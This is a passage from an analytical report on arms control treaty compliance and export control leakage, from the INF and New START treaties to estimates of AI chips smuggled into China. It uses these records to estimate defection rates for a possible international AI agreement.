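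Russia came to regret the treaty because countries nearer its borders were acquiring missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having. According to the State Department's 2019 compliance report, excerpted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia's defence minister told his American counterpart in October 2004 that Moscow wanted to leave. In 2007 the minister suggested that both countries leave together, but Washington declined. Russia then proposed extending the ban to all countries, but the proposal failed.

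By then, according to the State Department, Russia had probably already begun to develop a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty allowed tests of sea-launched and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land, even at long range. Russia allegedly tested the 9M729 to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, as if it were such a missile, and then to less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test would look legal by itself, so an observer had to know that both launchers had fired the same missile to recognise the violation.

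| Date | Event | Years since the first flight test |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Flight tests begin | 0 |
| May 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia in private | 5 |
| July 2014 | The United States accuses Russia publicly | 6 |
| November 2016 | The treaty's joint commission meets, for the first time since 2003 | 8 |
| Late 2017 | The United States names the missile | 9 |
| November 2018 | The United States explains publicly how Russia tested it | 10 |
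| August 2019 | The treaty ends | 11 |

Russia denied breaking the treaty and said that the missile it had fired to long range was a different one. The United States never published its evidence, though it shared some with NATO allies. Podvig and Woolf criticize Washington for making its case slowly and secretively, but they judge that it had convincing proof. So Russia very probably broke the treaty, in a way that defeated its purpose. By the end of 2018 it had deployed several battalions of the disputed missile.

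Russia also made accusations, some as early as 2000, about American target missiles, armed drones and the land-based launchers of a missile defence system in Europe. The complaint about launchers had the most substance, because the US Navy fires cruise missiles from the same type of launcher at sea. The United States said that all three were legal but never satisfied Russia about the launchers, and no neutral body existed to decide such disputes.

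American officials raised the 9M729 missile with senior Russian officials more than 30 times, put two Russian organizations on a trade blacklist and funded research on a missile of their own. Russia kept deploying the 9M729 anyway. In February 2019 the United States suspended its treaty obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal.

A satellite photograph could show that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation, because the violation consisted of where the radar was and which way it faced. The missile dispute was harder to resolve this way because a photograph does not show a missile's range. An AI agreement would more often face this second problem, since satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its computers are doing.

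### START and New START

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) ran from 1994 to 2009. It required extensive inspections and deep cuts in long-range missiles and bombers, which reduced the number of warheads they carried by nearly half. The American compliance reports found no lasting violation, though Podvig and Woolf describe a case that could easily have become one.

START prohibited each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of missile. In the 2000s Russia's older multiple-warhead missiles were wearing out, and the only land-based intercontinental missile it was producing, the Topol-M, carried a single warhead. In 2007 Russia tested a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The treaty required a new type to differ substantially from the old, but the two were almost identical. The breach could have let Russia deploy hundreds of extra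 warheads.

Washington apparently decided not to press the issue. The joint commission agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint and attach a red box to the front of the missile's container so that inspectors could tell the two missiles apart. Officially, there was no violation. A compliance rate therefore depends partly on how much the other side wants to complain, and START's clean record is probably due in part to diplomatic restraint.

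The Moscow Treaty of 2002 called for further cuts, and the American reports found that Russia complied. New START replaced both agreements in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and used inspections, data exchanges and notifications to verify compliance. Its record on the weapons limits needs to be considered separately from its record on verification.

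| Period | Limits on weapons | Inspections and data |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 to March 2020 | Russia complied, by every American report | Working normally |
| March 2020 to July 2022 | No known breach | Both sides paused inspections because of the pandemic, but data exchanges continued |
| August 2022 to February 2023 | No known breach | Russia refused to let inspections resume |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit | Russia declared the treaty suspended, and both sides withheld data |

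In early 2023 the State Department judged that Russia's refusal of inspections violated New START. Soon afterwards a senior American official said there was no sign that Russia had exceeded the treaty's limits. Dodge objects that such signs would be hard to find once Russia had shut the inspectors out. That is a fair criticism, although satellites can still count missile silos and submarines. They cannot count the warheads inside a missile, so in its report on 2024 the State Department could not say that Russia had stayed under 1,550 warheads all year, though it saw no large-scale activity above the limits.

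Russia broke New START by stopping inspections, a central part of the bargain, while the treaty still bound it. But it did so openly, and there is no evidence that it then built up its forces quickly. The breach was much less dangerous to the United States than a secret arsenal would have been.

New START expired in February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By the end of those six months, Kommersant's Russian source said there was no dialogue at all.

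In July, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, blamed Washington for the treaty's end. He said American officials had confirmed they were ready to return stored warheads to service and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again, as Mamrov (2026) reports in *Гатилов*. In November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed that nuclear risks should be reduced, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*. This was a statement of intent and set no limits on weapons.

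### Conventional forces and Open Skies

Two wider agreements were meant to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited the ground and air forces that NATO and the Soviet bloc could keep there. The Treaty on Open Skies, in force since 2002, let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to take photographs.

Russia announced in 2007 that it was suspending the conventional forces treaty, which had no provision for suspension. The United States has treated Russia as in violation ever since. Russia also kept troops in Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine without those countries' consent. It did have a grievance, because it had ratified an updated version of the treaty and NATO governments refused to do the same until Russia met related commitments. Scharre and Lamberth think American plans for missile defences in eastern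 Europe probably prompted the suspension. Russia formally withdrew from the treaty in 2023.

Russia breached the Open Skies Treaty by limiting how far aircraft could fly over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and by refusing part of a flight over a military exercise in September 2019. These breaches were limited, since most flights went ahead, but the 2019 refusal blocked the kind of view the treaty was meant to provide. The United States left the treaty in November 2020.

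The 2020 withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty was the third American exit from an arms control treaty in 18 years, after the ABM and INF treaties. The United States gave the required notice each time, so none of the three counts as a defection. It blamed Russian violations for two of them. Other governments still lost whatever protection the treaties had given them.

### Does Moscow cheat by habit?

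Dodge calls the Russians "chronic cheaters" and argues that authoritarian governments ignore treaties when it suits them, while democracies keep them. Koch and colleagues write that arms control agreements nobody has violated are "rare indeed". Christopher Ford's review on New Paradigms Forum linked Russian compliance to the state of relations. He argues, more precisely, that Moscow treated its obligations as optional especially when it also saw an advantage in cheating.

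Podvig and Woolf compare the disputes over the radar, the red box and the cruise missile. They conclude instead that the two sides settled disputes when both wanted to keep the treaty, but failed to do so over the INF Treaty because, by 2018, neither government was willing to defend it.

Russia's record does not fit the claim of habitual cheating well. Ford lists the long-range nuclear treaties as "a success story" in which Russia had complied consistently up to 2020. From 2008 onwards, then, the Russian government was breaking the INF Treaty, which it had already asked to leave, while keeping START and later New START.

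The think tank's evidence is also selective. Koch and colleagues studied four cases, all of them violations, and acknowledge that this could skew their conclusions. Some American accusations were wrong. In the 1980s the United States suspected the Soviets of exceeding an agreed limit on the size of nuclear tests. Joint experiments later showed that the Soviet Union had not been cheating, as Ford's review acknowledges.

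Podvig and Woolf's explanation fits better, but it has two weaknesses. It risks being circular, because the easiest evidence that both sides wanted a treaty is that they saved it. This is less of a problem for the INF case, because Russia said it wanted to leave years before the United States accused it of a violation. The explanation also does not cover the Soviet biological weapons programme, which broke a treaty the Soviet Union had helped write.

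Whether a state cheats seems to depend on how easily it can hide a breach, as well as on whether it wants to stay in the treaty. The biological weapons ban had no inspectors, and Russia began work on its illegal missile only after the INF inspections had ended. Nobody has publicly shown a serious secret breach of a US–Russian nuclear arms treaty while inspectors were visiting. Inspections may have deterred cheating, or the good relations that made inspections possible may also have made cheating less attractive, and probably both are true. Either way, an AI agreement whose inspections expired before its limits would repeat the INF Treaty's mistake.

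Both camps accept that compliance tends to get worse as relations do. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Koch and colleagues quote, called this the arms control paradox, meaning that the hostility that makes states need limits also makes them unlikely to accept any. For a US–China agreement, a defection rate taken from years of friendly relations would therefore underestimate defection in a crisis.

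Scharre and Lamberth think the Cold War treaties succeeded largely because only two countries mattered, so even a good agreement between two powers may not last once other countries matter too. Fears about North Korea and Iran later weakened the ABM Treaty, Russian and American worries about Chinese missiles weakened the INF Treaty, and Washington's wish to include China weakened New START. An AI agreement between the two leading countries would face the same pressure if a third caught up.

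### Agreements kept, broken and abandoned

The table leaves out SALT II, which never took effect, and treats the naval treaties as one agreement.

| Agreement | Bound the main rivals | Breach | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | 1922–1936 | Overweight ships | Japan refused to renew |
| SALT I limits on offensive weapons | 1972–1977 | None established | Expired |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Soviet radar, later dismantled | United States withdrew |
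| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Russian missile | United States withdrew |
| Conventional forces in Europe | 1992–2023 | Russian suspension | Russia withdrew |
| START | 1994–2009 | None declared | Expired |
| Open Skies | 2002–2020 | Russian limits on flights | United States withdrew |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003–2011 | None established | New START replaced it |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Russian halt to inspections | Expired |

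The parties kept three of the nine agreements and broke six, and the violator fully corrected the breach only in the radar case. Excluding the overweight ships and the restricted flights as lesser breaches leaves four broken agreements, or 44 percent. Five of the nine were abandoned by at least one party, and the other four expired or were replaced. None of the nine now binds both Washington and Moscow.

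Scharre and Lamberth reach a more favorable verdict because they judge an agreement by whether it restrained the parties, not by whether anyone broke it. They class the limits on long-range nuclear weapons as successful, and the ABM and INF treaties as successes that later collapsed. The INF Treaty kept a class of missiles out of both arsenals for about 20 years before Russia's first illegal test.

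The six treaties that only Washington and Moscow signed are the closest match for a US–China agreement. Moscow defected from three of them. There is no established case of Washington defecting from any, though it withdrew from two. Counting each party to each treaty separately, the defection rate is 25 percent (three of 12), but half of the treaties had a defection. These rates rest on only six treaties between the same two countries, and reclassifying one treaty would move the per-treaty rate by 17 percentage points.

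## Export controls, from Cold War machine tools to AI chips

The treaties described so far require states to give up their own weapons, whereas export controls are agreements among suppliers to withhold goods from a buyer that has usually promised nothing. Most of these agreements are political understandings rather than treaties. Each government writes a shared list of goods into its own law and enforces it on its own companies. The goods can therefore still reach the buyer when every government keeps its word, if a company lies to its licensing office or a broker resells what it bought.

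The natural measure for export controls is leakage, the share or number of controlled goods that reach buyers the controls were meant to exclude. A supplier government defects only if it breaks its own promise, for example by secretly licensing a sale it had agreed to refuse.

| Arrangement | Period | Suppliers | Who is meant to go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949–1994 | 17 Western-aligned states by the end | The Soviet bloc and China |
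| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since 1974 | 48 states | States outside nuclear safeguards |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Since 1987 | 35 states | States seeking long-range missiles |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | 42 states | No named target |
| US controls on AI chips | Since 2022 | The United States, under its own law | Mainly China |

### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty and worked from an annex of the American embassy in Paris. Members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses, and promised not to sell the listed goods to communist countries. In the early years, the United States could threaten to cut off aid to an ally that sold strategic goods.

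A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception, and any of them could refuse. By the late 1970s members were making more than a thousand requests a year and refusing few. The United States, which pressed hardest for strict lists, also asked for the most exceptions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it called for an end to exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union.

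Some of the most disputed transfers were legal. In 1972 the United States let the Soviet Union buy 164 American machines for grinding tiny ball bearings. Critics later said the bearings had made Soviet missiles more accurate, while others thought the Soviet Union could have managed without them. The sale counts as neither defection nor leakage, since the American government licensed it.

The best-known illegal sale involved a Japanese and a Norwegian company. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, shipped eight computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. The four largest could shape submarine propellers very precisely and cost about $17 million. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine had told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling simpler models.

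In December 1985 an employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom. The ministry asked Toshiba Machine about it and dropped the matter when the company denied it. American officials gathered more evidence, and the affair became public in early 1987. The detection lag was about three years to the first report and more than four to public exposure, even though the employee had sent an accurate account to the right office.

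The companies' punishment was severe by the standards of export controls. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm. In 1988 the US Congress barred Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian trading company from the American market for three years and stopped the government from buying most Toshiba products. Japan also lengthened prison terms for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff. A Tokyo court convicted two Toshiba Machine employees but gave them suspended sentences.

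No evidence emerged that the Japanese or Norwegian cabinet knowingly approved the sale, so neither country counts as a defector here. That classification is harder to defend for Norway, because the state owned Kongsberg. Norwegian police also found that companies in several other CoCom countries had sold similar machines to the Soviet Union.

The harm is harder to establish than the offence. Members of Congress quoted costs as high as $30 billion for restoring the American lead in tracking submarines. But Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, and a spy ring in the US Navy had already told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear them. The machines probably helped the Soviet navy make good propellers faster and in larger numbers.

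Nobody has a reliable figure for how much controlled technology got past CoCom. A 1985 US government paper said that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year were benefiting from Western equipment and documents. Its main source was a KGB officer who had passed the Soviet collection plans to France. The figure is a poor guide to CoCom's leakage because it covers published documents as well as controlled goods, and the US government wanted tighter controls when it released the paper.

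Western specialists in the 1980s commonly put Soviet computers and microelectronics five to ten years behind the West's. The lag is evidence that the embargo had not collapsed, but central planning, secrecy and poor manufacturing would have held the Soviet Union back even without an embargo. Five to ten years is therefore closer to an upper bound on CoCom's effect than to an estimate of it. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that the controls were costing the American economy about $9 billion a year.

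### The Khan network

Supplier states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. Its members agree to sell nuclear equipment only for uses under international safeguards. The case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who later supplied nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, showed that the agreement covered little.

A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the early 1970s and took the designs of European centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, back to Pakistan. Pakistan was then able to buy many of the parts in Europe because they had ordinary industrial uses, and governments mostly controlled only complete centrifuges and equipment made specially for them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not add a list of such dual-use goods until 1992, after inspectors in Iraq had seen how much Iraq had bought.

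By then Khan was selling as well as buying. His network's first known deal was in 1987. Its engineers and middlemen included Swiss, German, British and South African citizens, but its trading hub was in Dubai and its largest known workshop was in Malaysia, and neither the United Arab Emirates nor Malaysia belonged to the suppliers' group. In October 2003 American and British officials had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him almost at once. The network was publicly exposed 16 years after its first known deal, although Western intelligence services had been watching parts of it for some time.

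Pakistan's government said it had known nothing. Even if it had known, it would not have broken the rules of the NPT or the suppliers' group, because Pakistan had joined neither. A count of governments' broken promises would therefore miss almost all of an operation that sold enrichment technology to three countries and gave at least one of them a weapon design. In April 2004 the Security Council tried to close this gap by requiring every state to control such exports.

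The buyers still had trouble using what they bought. Iran had centrifuge designs in 1987 but began enriching uranium on an industrial scale only about twenty years later. Libya bought parts for thousands of centrifuges and never had a working plant. When controlled goods need rare skills to assemble and run, a state can obtain them without gaining the ability to use them.

### Missiles and the Wassenaar Arrangement

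Seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Members agree to refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and to use their judgement about smaller systems and parts. Because the guidelines are not legally binding and permit rare exceptions, it is hard for an export to count as a violation.

China has never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, but in the early 1990s it promised the United States that it would follow the regime's guidelines. American intelligence concluded that China had sent Pakistan complete M-11 missiles, which have a range of roughly 300 kilometres. China denied breaking its promise. The United States imposed sanctions on China in 1993 for transferring missile parts, but for years it avoided formally finding that China had transferred whole missiles. That finding would have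 triggered much heavier sanctions under American law. In 2000 the United States found that Chinese organisations had helped the missile programmes of Pakistan and Iran, but it waived the penalties in return for a new Chinese promise. The M-11 case is the clearest evidence in this group of a government probably breaking a supply commitment. It is also one of the few cases that bear on how China behaves under limits of this kind.

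Western members have stretched the guidelines too. In 1998 Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile that American officials thought was over the threshold, and they delivered it despite the objection. In 2020 the United States unilaterally relaxed the rule for large, slow drones after failing to persuade the other members to change it. Calling either a defection would be harsh, because both were open disputes about what the guidelines meant.

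The regime has probably had some effect. Argentina abandoned an advanced missile project with Egypt and Iraq in the early 1990s, partly because American pressure and supplier controls had made it slow and expensive. But North Korea, which never joined, kept selling missiles to Iran, Pakistan and Syria.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and is weaker by design. Members tell one another about some of their sales and refusals of arms and dual-use goods, but no member can veto another's sale. Changes to the control list require consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block them. Russia has held up many changes since invading Ukraine in 2022, and Western governments have increasingly written new controls into national law instead.

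### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and it tightened the rule a year later. China never agreed to these controls, and selling the restricted chips is legal there. Purchases by Chinese companies therefore count as leakage from the US controls, not as China breaking an agreement.

Gregory Allen testified to the House science committee that there was no public evidence that chips made by Nvidia, the dominant American supplier, were smuggled on a large scale before October 2023. Industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had predicted that smuggling would grow (CNAS 2023). It reasoned that a fixed performance limit would cover more chips as the industry improved its products, which would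 create more chances to divert them.

CNAS (2025) made the first serious estimate of how many chips were smuggled to China, putting the 2024 total at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If the middle figure is right, smuggled chips supplied about 10 percent of the computing power for training AI that China acquired that year, though estimates of that share range from 1 to 40 percent.

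The most detailed estimate since then is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power, and works from both the sellers' and the buyers' side of the trade.

To estimate smuggling from the buyers' end, Epoch AI follows CNAS in multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one moves. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips. A middle guess of 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 18 percent of smuggled chips bypass these sellers, which raises the total to roughly 146,000. Multiplying the low ends of both ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million, which explains why the published ranges are so wide.

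Epoch AI estimated smuggling from the suppliers' end. It added up the cases that prosecutors and reporters had alleged by the end of 2025, a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that a quarter of the diverted computing power has been detected, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. It based this figure partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is reasonable without better evidence, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

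Epoch AI also compared its results with those of CNAS and with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. The figures below are in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Period | CNAS | Zakaria | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses CNAS's figure | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
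| Both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

These three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives a figure of over 450,000 smuggled chips for the two years, but this also comes from an existing estimate, so it adds no new evidence.

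Two of the alleged cases account for nearly nine-tenths of Epoch AI's 282,000. In the larger one, American prosecutors allege that people at the server maker Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company, which sent many of them on to China. The only firm figure in the indictment for servers that reached China is $510 million.

The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese customers. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Megaspeed is innocent, the alleged total falls to about 171,000.

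On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had denied this for years. American officials say that a Megaspeed executive had contact with a Chinese spy agency. If Chinese intelligence helped obtain the chips, the leakage was partly state policy, though not a defection.

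### Newer evidence and China's total

Evidence published since April 2026 mostly suggests that more chips were smuggled than previously estimated. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. A sixfold difference in such a closely watched product is suspicious, although trade statistics often differ for innocent reasons and not every server holds AI chips. This is the only estimate that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors finding a case.

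Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS study, cites a report that one Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would equal about half of Epoch AI's central estimate for the two years. The report relies on two people who know the executive, and Epoch AI's estimate may already include some of these chips.

*No Red Flags*, by the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), gives the highest recent figure for restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China, more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. Newer chips do more computing for the same power, which would raise the H100 equivalent. But the figure was published in December 2026 and may include almost a year of smuggling that Epoch AI did not cover.

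Epoch AI's 660,000 is still the best single estimate for the end of 2025, though the true figure could be further above it than below it. As with treaty compliance, how significant the number is depends on the total it is compared with.

| 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as a share of | Share |
|---|---|
| All AI computing power in the world | About 3% |
| China's computing power, including what it rents abroad | About 24% |
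| Computing power physically in China | About a third |

The middle row uses ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The other two shares are Epoch AI's. By these estimates, hardware smuggled to China made up 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but a third of the hardware in China, so an American official could cite the first figure to defend the controls and a critic could cite the second to fault them. Across Epoch AI's range, the smuggled share of hardware in China runs from about a fifth to well over half.

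The critic's measure is more useful for judging the controls, because they are meant to limit China's supply. But it omits a large legal source of computing power, since Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in other countries without breaking American rules. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

### Prosecutions and new rules

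Courts have dealt with only a small part of the alleged trade. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists 14 defendants in five American prosecutions. In one case, a Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while a Taiwanese broker pleaded guilty in November 2026. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia in that case.

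In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China. They described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure. This was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company's owner in a separate American case. In Singapore, the chief executive of another Nvidia customer has pleaded not guilty to related charges.

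As with Khan's network, much of the trade runs through countries that were not part of the original controls. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. In October 2026 it announced that it had stopped a shipment of servers worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That amount is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures.

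The United States has repeatedly changed its rules on chip exports to China. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. By then China had legally imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The sudden ban seems to have increased smuggling, and more than $1 billion of restricted chips reportedly entered China in the following three months. The United States lifted the ban in July, and China then discouraged its companies from buying the H20. In December 2025 the United States allowed sales of the much stronger H200.

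The IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule on H200s could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so this one decision could have supplied more computing power than two years of smuggling, by the central estimate. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had arrived by November 2026. A supplier can undo its own controls by licensing exports more quickly than smugglers can by evading them, and measures of leakage don't include licensed exports.

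The latest change, by contrast, tightened the controls. On 16 November 2026, the day President Trump left for Asia and a meeting with Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at both the smuggling of chips and the renting of their computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires data centres anywhere in the world to have a licence for their chips if they provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. It also requires a licence for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer's headquarters are in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to tell how much smuggling and renting it will stop.

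### Delay, higher cost or failure

Smuggling raises the price of chips. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips may resell for one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges, and in one case chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Prices like these would deter a university department, but a large technology company might well pay them, and a government that thought its security depended on AI certainly would.

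The stronger evidence that the controls work is how little computing power China can produce for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Shortages of advanced memory are the main obstacle, and Huawei's chips are likely to stay three to four years behind until 2030. Part of this shortfall comes from separate controls on memory and on the machines that make chips. Those machines are fewer, bigger and harder to run without the manufacturer's help, so they probably get past the controls less often than chips do.

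The controls' effect on the pace of AI itself is less clear. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. The article attributes this to both export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a better one. The controls would therefore explain only part of the gap, as with the Soviet lag in computers. Nine months is short compared with the years that CoCom may have gained, but AI develops much faster than submarines did.

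The controls have therefore delayed China and raised its costs, but they have not denied it advanced chips. That may be enough for a country that wants to stay ahead of a rival, since a lead of some months is useful even if chips keep getting through. Smuggled chips also become outdated, because computing power per dollar was doubling about every two years, as CNAS noted in 2023. Smugglers therefore have to keep supplying new chips for their customers to keep up.

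An agreement meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI system has a harder task, because the total amount that leaks matters more than the gap between rivals. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025. These chips are scattered among many owners, so one project could not easily use them all. But unlike Libya's centrifuge parts, they work soon after somebody plugs them in, and a project that needed only a tenth of them would be much easier to hide.

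## What the five records show when counted the same way

Most states kept most of these agreements. Under the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, between 1 and 4 percent of all parties were caught cheating. Among capable parties, the share is 8 to 38 percent, depending on the agreement and which disputed cases one counts as violations.

In the table, an asterisk marks a figure that includes disputed cases. The other figures include only defections that an international body found or that the country itself later confirmed. Detection lags end at the first official discovery.

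| Agreements | Defectors among all parties | Defectors among capable parties | New defections per 100 capable party-years | Detection lag | Verification | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 of 186 (2.7%); 8 (4.3%)* | 5 of 23 (22%); 8 (35%)* | 0.5; 0.8* | 3–20 years | IAEA inspections | 1 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 2 of 193 (1.0%); 3 (1.6%)* | 2 of 8 (25%); 3 (38%)* | 1.0; 1.5* | 3–8 years | OPCW inspections, mostly of declared sites | 0 |
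| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 of 189 (1.6%); 6 (3.2%)* | 3 of 23 (13%); 6 (26%)* | 0.3; 0.6* | 4–13 years | None | 0 |
| Six treaties between Washington and Moscow | 1 of 12 (8%); 3 (25%)* | The same | 0.5; 1.4* | 0–5 years* | Satellites, plus inspectors under three treaties | 2 |
| Export controls | No member government established | No member government established | Unknown | 3–16 years | National licensing and customs | 0 |

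The party-years behind the annual rates are approximate. The 23 capable parties to the NPT have each spent about 45 years in it on average, which makes roughly 1,000 party-years. The estimate for the biological convention is also 1,000, and the eight states that declared chemical stockpiles have about 200. The six treaties between Washington and Moscow ran for 104 years in total, or 208 party-years counting two parties to each treaty. Moscow has admitted only one breach of them, the Krasnoyarsk radar.

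Export controls have no comparable rate of state defection, because companies and brokers caused most of the leakage. China's probable missile sales to Pakistan come closest to a defection, but China never joined the suppliers' group.

Even the nuclear figures without an asterisk are open to dispute. Governments have disagreed about whether breaking a safeguards agreement also breaks the NPT itself. James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2009), urged members to agree that it does, so that the Security Council would take such breaches more seriously. Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, ignores the legal findings and counts the members that were seeking a bomb, of which he finds nine since 1968. These appear to be the eight in the table's wider count plus South Korea, whose addition would raise the share of capable parties to 39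 percent.

Some exits followed defections. North Korea left the NPT after its cheating was discovered, as Ford recounts, and the United States left the INF Treaty over Russia's cheating. Discovering cheating may therefore end an agreement instead of repairing it.

The evidence is also narrower than the table makes it look. The 11 defections without an asterisk come from only seven states, and Iraq, Libya, Syria and the Soviet Union account for eight of them. Gibbons (2021) similarly notes that the governments of North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran broke international norms in several other areas too. Much of the record therefore shows how a few unusual governments behaved. Including Russia's disputed cases does not add a new country if Russia is counted with the Soviet Union.

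### From annual rates to decades

An annual defection rate of 1 percent adds up when an agreement has several parties and has to last for years. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate for NPT members is 1.14 percent a year. At that rate, a party has a 98.86 percent chance of getting through one year without defecting and about an 89 percent chance of getting through ten (0.9886^10), which leaves an 11 percent chance of defection. If five such parties sign an agreement, the chance that they all get through ten years is about 56 percent (0.9886^50), so the chance of at least one defector is about 44 percent.

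The chance of at least one defection is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*n* × *t*), where *r* is the annual defection rate per party, *n* is the number of parties and *t* is the number of years.

| Annual rate | One party, ten years | Two parties, ten years | Five parties, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (biological convention) | 3% | 6% | 14% |
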